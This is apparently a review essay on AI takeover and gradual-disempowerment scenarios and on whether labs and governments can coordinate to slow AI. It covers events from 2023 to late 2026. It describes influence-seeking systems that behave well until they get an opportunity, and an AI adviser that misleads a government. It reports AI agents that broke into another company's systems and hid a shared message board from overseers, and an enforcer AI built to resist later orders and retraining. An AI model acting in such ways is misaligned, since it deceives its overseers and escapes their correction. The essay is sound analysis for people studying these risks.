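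Clarke and colleagues did not ask researchers whether rivals could agree to hold back. Two researchers could have given Part I the same probability for different reasons, one because bad statistics would fool everyone and the other because competition would stop anyone from reacting. The war scenario comes closest to a pure bargaining failure, and the median researcher thought it about as likely as a takeover by one hostile system. The list of scenarios did not include Critch's Production Web because he had not published it yet.

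### Why slow stories need a lasting failure

Three months after the survey came out, *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compared seven stories by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals those systems have. It ordered the slow stories by how far the systems' goals are from what people want. Part I of *What failure looks like* comes first and Part II last, with Christiano's 2021 story and then the Production Web between them.

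They reasoned that a system trained only to increase production will cause more accidents that people notice than one trained on a rich set of measurements, which has to keep most of the world looking good. The people in the Production Web therefore have more warnings than the people in Part I, and it takes stronger competitive pressure to explain why they carry on.

Later that month, SammyDMartin and Clarke (2021) shared this comparison and a follow-up, *Investigating AI Takeover Scenarios*, in *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?*. Martin wrote the follow-up with Clarke's help, and mainly argued that fast and slow stories need different assumptions. In a fast story, a system improves so quickly that people have no time to respond once someone has released it. In a slow story, people have years to respond, so the writer has to explain why many companies and governments go on using a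 technology that keeps going wrong.

That is a demanding assumption. Suppose each warning has a 20 percent chance of leading to an agreement. If the outcomes are independent, ten warnings in a row will all fail only about 11 percent of the time. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a permanent obstacle rules out agreement, and that each warning otherwise has a 40 percent chance of success. The first warning still has a 20 percent chance of working, but all ten now fail about half the time. So a slow failure story needs a lasting obstacle to agreement, since chance alone is unlikely to make every warning fail over a long period.

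Fast stories depend less on a coordination failure, but only after the system is released. Rivals could still have agreed beforehand not to build it, and a race may explain why they didn't. Martin counted Critch's quickest version of the Production Web as a fast story because its automated businesses spread within months, leaving people no real chance to organize.

### What the obstacle might be

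Competition is the obvious candidate, but the two posts disagree about how much of it Christiano's 2021 story needs. Clarke and Martin's comparison says it probably needs somewhat more than Part I, because people receive more warnings and don't stop. Martin's follow-up says it needs less, because people work together to correct mistakes. Both can be right if competition discourages people from stopping more than it discourages them from correcting mistakes. Companies may be willing to fix a fraudulent factory, which costs them little, but still refuse to close it.

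Martin also described an obstacle that has little to do with rivals. It depends on what he called "hackability", or how far people can correct AI systems through a series of small fixes. If small fixes always work, people end up with safe systems, and if they never work, people see repeated failures and may well stop. The dangerous case is in between, where the fixes work on weaker systems but stop working on stronger ones. People then respond to each warning with a repair that seems to work, and give the systems more to do. Governments might be able to sign a treaty, but each repair would make one look less necessary.

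Warnings can also make agreement harder. In one of Martin's scenarios, an AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies and autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can stop them. The damage and the loss of trust leave people less able to deal with the next disaster.

Like Shulman, Martin compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change. AI would be similar to nuclear weapons only if people had already seen a smaller version of the disaster, the harm came soon after the bad decision, and leaders were sure in advance that using the system would be catastrophic. Climate change was the less hopeful comparison. The world kept burning more fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of warming appeared in the 1960s, partly because the benefits came before the harm. Critch's Flash War resembles the nuclear case, and Part I of *What failure looks like* is closer to the climate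 case.

The posts show how badly rivals would have to fail to coordinate for each slow story to happen. They leave open whether rivals would fail that badly, because Martin did not try to predict what companies and governments would really do.

### Early and late agreement

Suppose the major firms and states can make and keep an agreement to limit delegation. An early agreement is one they reach while people can still check what AI systems are doing and could manage without them, and a late agreement is one they reach after that. In both cases rivals can agree, but they still need a reason to.

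The timing of an agreement matters least when the AI systems do what they are told. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not assume that the machines would resist anyone, so two armies that had automated too much could still agree to put people back in charge. The armies would have to retrain officers and accept slower decisions, but the systems would obey the order to stand down. Similarly, the countries in the Flash War could agree at any time before the first false alarm to check alarms with each other. Some accidents would still happen in both cases, because careless operators and faulty sensors can cause them even without a rival.

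An early agreement that covered the whole economy would probably prevent the Production Web, though in the quickest version of the story governments would need to have the agreement ready before anyone released the software. A late agreement might achieve very little, because people would already depend on automated companies that it couldn't bind.

Part I depends less on rivalry than it first appears. A single world government would have no competitors, but it would still need to know whether its police were reducing crime, and reported crime would still be easier to measure than actual crime. Its officials could be fooled just as national officials could. If governments waited to agree on a treaty until the statistics were already misleading, they would probably judge the treaty by something measurable, such as the number of reported violations, and AI systems could improve that number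 too.

For Part II, an early agreement would only have to last until researchers solved alignment. If they had a 5 percent chance of solving it each year, they would have about a 40 percent chance of solving it within 10 years and a 79 percent chance within 30. If the treaty also had a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, the odds would be about five to three that the solution came first. At that rate, a treaty would last slightly longer on average than the ABM Treaty did. A late agreement is much weaker, because the influence-seeking systems are already in place and may act before people can remove them.

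Christiano's 2021 story already includes agreements that work for a while, but it doesn't include a joint halt. The two countries could verify a halt only while people still understood the factories. So the story could still happen even if rivals are good at making treaties, as long as they agree to halt too late.

Shah's verdict therefore holds well for early agreement but less well for late. The two failures also affect each other, because an early agreement gives researchers more time to solve alignment, and aligned systems would make a treaty easier to monitor. By the late stage, solving alignment may not be enough either, because someone would still have to replace the systems already in charge.

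The table compares the accounts. Its last row covers *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humans could lose control of society even if no AI system ever seeks power.

| Account | Who must agree | What prevents it | Is an attempt shown? | Reason given | If agreement succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Rival states | No authority above them; disputes over limits and monitoring | Yes, in past treaties on missiles and ozone | States fear fighting at a slower speed than their enemies | Early or late, most of the pressure goes; ordinary accidents remain |
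| Christiano, 2019, Part I | Major states | No clear moment of recognition; a state that slows falls behind | No, some states slow down alone | People do get richer, and informed people disagree; little support for the military claim | Early: people keep control of what they can't measure. Late: the same bad proxies mislead the treaty's monitors |
| Christiano, 2019, Part II | States and companies that use AI | Uncertain danger and expensive precautions | No | Operators catch small failures, so clear warnings may never come | Early: more time for research. Late: the systems may act first |
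| Critch, 2021, Production Web | Companies and their governments | Competition, then public satisfaction, then dependence | No, governments regulate separately | Competition favors speed; almost nothing on why governments don't bargain | Early: largely prevents the failure. Late: people may be unable to enforce it |
| Critch, 2021, Flash War | Two hostile states | Distrust and no way to de-escalate | No | Critch states the distrust but doesn't explain it | At any time before a false alarm, the risk falls sharply |
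| Christiano, 2021 | The United States and China | Nobody proposes a joint halt | Yes for smaller treaties, no for a halt | Stopping alone means military irrelevance; no reason against stopping together | Early: a halt that people can check. Late: a treaty that nobody can check |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | States, under pressure from firms and voters | Companies influence politics; states need their citizens less | No | A detailed argument about lost dependence; a brief one about competing states | Early: could protect human influence. Late: governments may not want it |

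### When governments stop needing citizens

Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons that economies and governments serve people. Some are deliberate, such as voting and boycotts. They think a less visible reason may matter more: companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century. If AI systems do most of the work, then by default that money will go elsewhere and people will lose much of their influence.

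This argument challenges the other half of Shah's verdict. Each AI system could faithfully serve the company or agency that owns it while society stops serving humans. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

Kulveit and colleagues also consider the objection that people would notice the problem and organize to stop it. They answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. People might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies that profit from replacing workers will use some of that profit to influence politicians and public opinion. The companies then replace more workers and have more money to spend on influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping policy and attitudes to smoking.

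The earlier accounts mostly assumed that a government would want to save its citizens if it could. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Their best evidence is the rentier state, a country that lives on revenue from a source such as oil and so depends less on its people. Such states can more easily ignore their citizens and buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

Suppose a treaty to limit automation would raise a government's revenue from workers by 50 percent and cut its revenue from AI companies by 30 percent. A government that gets 80 of every 100 dollars from workers and 20 from AI companies would gain 34 dollars by signing. If the proportions were reversed, it would lose 14 dollars. The treaty would affect citizens the same way in both cases, but a government that cared only about revenue would sign while most of its money came from workers and refuse once most of it came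 from AI companies.

Officials care about more than revenue, and in a democracy voters can remove them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections may continue but mean less, because politicians will rely on AI systems to write laws and explain them. They also expect AI to make police and armies less dependent on people who might refuse an order. These are reasons to expect citizens to lose power gradually, but they aren't evidence of how fast it would happen. The leaders of oil states have also never had to decide whether to sign a treaty that might save their own lives.

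Their argument about rivalry between states is much thinner. They say that countries which rely on humans for defense or economic growth may fall behind those that give more power to AI, and that those who resist such pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is the familiar claim about what happens when one party holds back alone. They cite Critch and Russell's statement that people failed to agree on when to slow down, but don't explain why that would happen.

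They do recommend limits, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and restrictions on what AI systems may own. But they expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a limit the more money it costs them. And if only some countries adopt the limits, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least say. An agreement that every major state joined and kept would remove both problems, so their case for calling limits a stopgap largely assumes that rivals can't make one. They say only that success depends on international coordination "in the face of increasing pressures".

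The danger that governments lose interest in their own people would remain. An early agreement could partly reduce that danger if it protected the sources of citizens' influence as well as limiting AI. Redistribution alone might not, because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, people who live on state payments lose their economic power over the state, while the state gains economic power over them.

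They think intervention is still possible, but that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, was sympathetic to the argument and didn't know of a good solution either. All the known options seemed horrible to him, especially for anyone who rejects every collective method of steering the future. This leaves open whether governments could agree on one of those options.

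### Would people stay passive?

Jedlička (2026) made the most direct criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that stories of gradual decline treat society as a passive audience. In these stories, each change makes the next one worse, and almost nothing counteracts the decline. Jedlička expected people to form movements, strike, sabotage systems and fight over what AI means, perhaps long before the most advanced systems arrived. Merely expecting these systems could cause a sudden social upheaval, which Jedlička called a social singularity.

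This is a useful correction to accounts in which nobody seriously objects, but the historical examples are less encouraging. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička admits that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. The Writers Guild of America did better when it went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. However, a strike works because an employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues had listed strikes among the things that would lose their force as AI replaced human labor, so a successful strike today doesn't refute them, though it does suggest that workers would be wise to make their demands early.

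Jedlička's discussion of railways offers more support for early agreement. Rival British companies built tracks of different widths until Parliament settled the matter with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than 20 incompatible widths, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one of them become the standard. Once railways have adopted a standard, changing it is very expensive. Jedlička used these cases to show that early decisions constrain later ones. This is usually mentioned as a danger, though it could also help a treaty last. If companies designed their factories and software around human approval from the start, removing it later would cost them something.

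Jedlička also objected that gradual stories assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control AI companies more tightly than either. These differences make it less likely that every country will fail in the same way at the same time. They may also make a common agreement harder, and Jedlička thought full global standardization was unlikely. If countries that hold back lose power to the rest, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, these differences would only determine which countries fell behind. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance within countries, but does not show that it would lead rival countries to hold back.

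Resistance might divide people further. Jedlička imagined a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and profits depend on AI, opposed by a movement of people who had lost their work or independence to it. The loyalists would have more money and political power. This resembles the lobbying Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that the loyalists face active opposition. A government under pressure from both sides might find it harder to commit to a treaty, since its rivals would wonder whether the next government would keep it.

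### Treaties that aligned AI could enforce

Some writers are more hopeful about agreement, if researchers solve alignment. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest building AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for bargaining. Shulman argued in 2021 that honest AI advisers would help governments avoid a catastrophe. A more recent forum commenter went further, in reply to the worry that groups that protect human values will always lose to groups that don't. The commenter argued that if alignment is solvable, making an agreement should be at least as easy as anything else superintelligent systems could help people do.

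The commenter's example came from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. The United States and China each have a superintelligent system, and the two systems design a third, called Consensus-1. Its main purpose is to enforce a treaty, which takes priority over any later orders and any attempt to retrain it. In the original scenario, the American system is aligned and the Chinese one is not. In a variation the commenter preferred, both systems advise their governments to build the enforcer together, and the world flourishes without coming under American control.

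Such an enforcer would address two problems that the earlier accounts left open. It could inspect a rival's laboratories without passing on what it learned, which human inspectors can't easily promise, and neither government would have to trust the other to punish violations. But like Critch's stories, in which there is no such treaty, the example shows only what somebody can imagine.

Both governments would need to be confident that the enforcer was neutral. Using the payoffs from the two-firm game, suppose a working treaty is worth 3 to each side and no treaty is worth 1. If the enforcer secretly favors the other side, a government that trusts it gets 0. The government should still accept the enforcer if the chance of this is below two-thirds, because having no treaty is also a poor outcome. But nobody could overrule this enforcer afterward. If a biased enforcer would leave the losing side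 with −10 instead of 0, the government should accept only if the chance of bias is below about 15 percent. Governments might therefore prefer a weaker enforcer that they could switch off, even though it would make cheating easier.

Like Shulman's honest advisers, the enforcer might arrive too late. AI systems would design it, so companies and states would have to rely on ordinary inspectors and diplomats for any agreement about how quickly to develop those systems.

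The commenter also worried that the most important problem might be the "intelligence curse", the idea that governments and companies that get their wealth from AI will stop investing in people, much as some oil states have. A treaty between two such governments could keep the peace between them while doing nothing for their citizens. If the enforcer put the treaty above all later orders, the citizens would also find it very hard to change the terms.

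## 2023 to December 2026: what companies and governments did when asked to slow down

In most of the accounts from 2019 to 2021, rivals never try to stop together. Since 2023, companies and governments have had several chances to try, and what they did helps test the accounts' assumptions. Most of the measures they considered would limit development (how fast companies build more capable AI systems) rather than delegation (how many decisions they hand over to those systems). A company could therefore comply with almost all of the measures and still hand over more decisions every month.

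### A letter and a promise

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and every key developer would join, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No major developer paused, and no government imposed a pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

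The signers had asked for joint restraint, so the refusal gives the pessimists some support. But it doesn't show why the companies refused. They may have wanted to pause but feared one another, or they may have thought a pause would do no good. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. A joint pause might have slowed OpenAI little and held its competitors back, so fear of competitors doesn't explain its refusal very well.

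In May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a policy defining what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a system if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. METR counted 12 companies with published policies by March 2025, including some that had joined after the summit.

Each company chose its own thresholds, and some reserved the right to loosen their commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had dropped its pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. These changes support the assumption that companies find it hard to promise restraint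 on their own. OpenAI's exception also resembles the strategy that sustains cooperation in a repeated game. Like that strategy, it works only if a company can tell what its rivals are doing.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic later slowed down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first big stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

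If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest competitor, the six-week delay used up about half its lead. The 2013 race model predicts something similar, since its strongest team can be as careful as its lead allows. The delay therefore weakens the claim that nobody can slow down alone. It doesn't show that a company could slow down for a year, and it is too early to know whether competitors used the six weeks to catch up.

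The six-week delay may also achieve little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company may have better methods by the time pretraining starts.

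Outsiders can't easily confirm even this much restraint. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. A company that wanted to hide its work would be harder to check than Anthropic, which wants people to know that it is holding back.

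Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first is about rivals, and it would not apply to a pause that those states joined and kept. If the other two are right, Anthropic might not want a long pause even if everyone took part. The lack of a long pause is therefore only partly a bargaining failure, because some parties don't think they would gain from one.

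Another commenter used rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. The argument that the careful company would make things worse by quitting assumes that it would otherwise win. If it has a one-in-three chance of winning, staying raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 percent. If its presence also speeds up the race enough to lower the chance of a good outcome by more than 7 points, whoever wins, the world would be better off if it quit, even if nobody followed.

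Amodei believes a careful company also makes its competitors more careful. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. The evidence for this is his own account. The effect resembles the race to the top that Hunt found in aviation, except that the pressure comes from job candidates rather than nervous passengers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked the idea but had doubts. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he suggests that candidates may name a practice mainly because they want Anthropic to hire them, and objects that the company is also encouraging others to race toward superintelligence.

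### Where to draw the line

On November 30, 2026, the same day as Amodei, OpenAI made a proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

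Altman and Brockman also argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. In 2021 Christiano and Shulman had expected aligned systems to keep their owners informed, so OpenAI's view on this point is closer to Critch's.

A leading developer has now said publicly that it would accept a limit if its competitors did. No company in Critch's stories makes such an offer, so this weakens the assumption that rivals won't even open negotiations. But a company risks little by making an offer that takes effect only if everyone accepts, and by early December this one was still only a proposal.

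Agreement on where to draw the lines was one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's four requirements, and the companies soon disagreed about it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives the pieces that really come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

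exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that always gave the right piece of text a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four options. Better models score lower, so an agreement would set a minimum score. An inspector with access to a model could calculate its score on text that the company had never seen.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that labs could easily game it. He also thought a perplexity limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward its successes. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it better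 at predicting text. The limit might therefore have the weakness Schelling saw in missile treaties, which capped the number of weapons while engineers kept improving them.

The two companies were at least discussing a limit in public, and one had shared figures that might help set it. Their disagreement supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view that rivals who share a fear may still struggle to define what to forbid.

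Companies have agreed more easily on measures that don't slow them down. On September 29, 2026, US President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signers included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The White House was considering whether to make the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Similarly, governments in Christiano's 2021 story readily adopt drone rules that don't make their country less competitive. The accord doesn't show whether the same companies would agree to measures that did slow them down.

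### Has antitrust law stood in the way?

Critch hinted in 2021 that antitrust law might explain why boards couldn't agree to slow down. US law does treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as a serious violation, and companies can't count on safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that AI developers pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities in a model, and listed competition law among the obstacles.

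However, no US agency or court is known to have blocked an AI safety agreement. This is weak evidence that antitrust law is harmless, because companies may have dropped plans on their lawyers' advice without telling anyone. But competitors can legally lobby together for a law that binds them all, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act also protects some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. So antitrust law can at most explain the lack of a private deal.

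### Delegation inside Anthropic

While Anthropic was delaying one training run, it was handing more of its own work to Claude. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports figures from the company's securities filing. In the third quarter, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing code line by line.

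If an engineer wrote 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and is now responsible for 4,500, they would have about six seconds per line if they spent an entire eight-hour day reading. Engineers can run automated tests or read only the riskiest parts, but they can't check all the code as closely as they once did.

Claude also does a growing share of Anthropic's research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic relied on its own models for the ratings behind this estimate.

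These figures support the first step of the Production Web, in which companies hand work to software because the software is good at it. They also show that delegation can increase very quickly at a company whose leaders say they worry about going too fast. They don't show that competition is the reason, since a monopoly would also benefit from cheaper code, or that people have lost control, since Anthropic's engineers can still reject what Claude produces.

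Amodei does want a limit at the far end. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI systems build their own successors without human intervention and understanding. He proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly better model to help develop future ones. Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days. Lifland gives these median estimates of the effects:

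| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and they depend on the waiting period staying in force for as long as AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. Still, even the 14-day wait would do more than the six-week delay in pretraining. The wait is also one of the few measures that directly limit delegation, because people and older systems have to do the research until it ends.

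### A warning shot

Christiano argued in 2019 that operators might catch small AI failures so reliably that the public would never get a clear warning. The public got one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. No one discovered until afterward that OpenAI's models had been sharing a message board for months.

Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as the details came out. Around the same time, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed an open letter in which they wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, July 28, 2026). OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace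 the Frontier*. Mowshowitz added that companies and governments would have to lay the groundwork in advance, or they might be unable to coordinate when needed.

The White House accord followed in September. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). It is hard to tell how much of the wider response the incident caused, because AI was also improving quickly and the employees' letter appeared at about the same time.

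So a warning did come and people did respond, but by early December the response had not included any binding limit on development. Only four or five months had passed, though. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and people usually cite that treaty as a success. Governments may not have that long with AI, since the racing labs in Gan's model overtake top human experts within 18 months of automating coding.

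Christiano's deeper worry is about influence-seeking systems that behave well while they wait for a better opportunity. The incident doesn't test this worry, because these agents misbehaved while people could still find out and stop them.

California didn't need any rival's consent to sue. If it wins, every company within reach of US courts will have more reason to pay for safeguards. But no one could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone who might have sued. Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable for careless harm even if they comply with safety laws, but that liability alone is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees.

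### Do strict governments back down?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress. None had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
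- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

In the Production Web, no government tries to set one rule for all the competing companies. These bills would set one for companies in the United States, so they weaken the assumption that legislators won't see the problem. Congress may not pass them, and even if it does, they would mainly regulate which models companies may build and release. A company could still get approval for a model and then use it to replace all its managers.

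In version 1c of the Production Web, some countries start with strict rules and loosen them as their economies fall behind. The European Union has similarly moved to delay parts of its AI Act. The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, lending and policing were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed waiting until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. By spring 2026, the European Parliament and the member governments had both backed the later dates.

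These rules matter more for delegation than most AI laws because they require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Commission pointed out that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, but it also presented the change as part of a plan to make Europe more competitive. This partly supports Critch, but the EU delayed the rules without abandoning them, and separate rules for developers of general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025.

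California, by contrast, passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei had publicly opposed an attempt that year to stop states from regulating AI at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California is a very large market. As with self-driving cars, a government seems better able to keep strict rules in place if companies would lose a lot by leaving.

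### Guardrails and chips

*Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026) quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Robert Work took a similar view of autonomous weapons. An agreement that restrained both countries could meet either man's condition.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, though the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

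Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterward that both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they "didn't get into the definition". He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI. Because the leaders didn't define the guardrails, their agreement leaves nothing to verify or enforce.

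A new US restriction on chips took effect on the day of the meeting. China had been getting around earlier export controls by renting computing power in other countries. The new rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, Morrison Foerster, 2026).

A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's import ban by joining the treaty, but slowing AI development wouldn't exempt China from the chip rule, so the rule gives China no reason to slow down. It may even encourage China to make its own chips sooner. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy with a license, because it was trying to build its own supply. If China succeeds, the United States will have much less to offer in a negotiation.

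Chip controls could also make restraint easier, because a country with a longer lead can slow down with less risk of falling behind. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while it works with China on safety. Lifland agrees that slowing China down could provide more time, but expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends that the United States pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume its research as slowly as it could without losing.

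In this plan, one country would slow down first as an opening offer to the other, whereas in the failure accounts, acting alone puts a country at a lasting disadvantage. Neither country has deliberately slowed its national AI development, so nobody knows whether China would respond to such an offer or how quickly the country that made it would fall behind.

### Keeping people in charge of weapons

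The United States and China have been more specific about weapons. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise, and an American official had urged China and Russia that May to do the same. Russia was not part of the Lima statement. China's agreement is a small example of a state accepting the same limit on delegation as its rivals.

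Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Bessent described the limit in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in major military actions. A system that automatically shoots down incoming rockets would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

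If both sides kept even the narrower rule, it would prevent the first version of Critch's Flash War, in which machines launch an all-out attack by themselves. Because the rule only requires that a human be involved, it would not prevent the second, in which people launch the attack under orders to retaliate whenever a machine reports a threat.

A direct line between the two governments might help more in that case, since officials could use it to check an alarm before firing. The governments have not said whether the new incident channel would cover military alarms, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

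These statements weaken the assumption that hostile states can't agree to limit delegation. They are a fairly easy test of it, because leaders have their own reasons to want control of their nuclear weapons. It would be harder to agree on Work's exception for decisions too fast for a person, which the statements leave unsettled. An army that expects to lose a battle by waiting for human approval will have a strong reason to call the decision a minor one.

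### What inspectors could check

Most research on verification is about development. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips, which use a lot of power and come from only a few suppliers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explained how inspectors might use this. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a log of how it trained the model. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training to check that the log matched the records.

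Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a country used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. If the run needed only 0.1 percent of the chips, the chance would be 26 percent. Cheating therefore becomes easier as developers learn to train good models with less computing power. Inspectors also can't sample chips they don't know about, so they would have to track chips from the factory.

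In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development and use. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programs.

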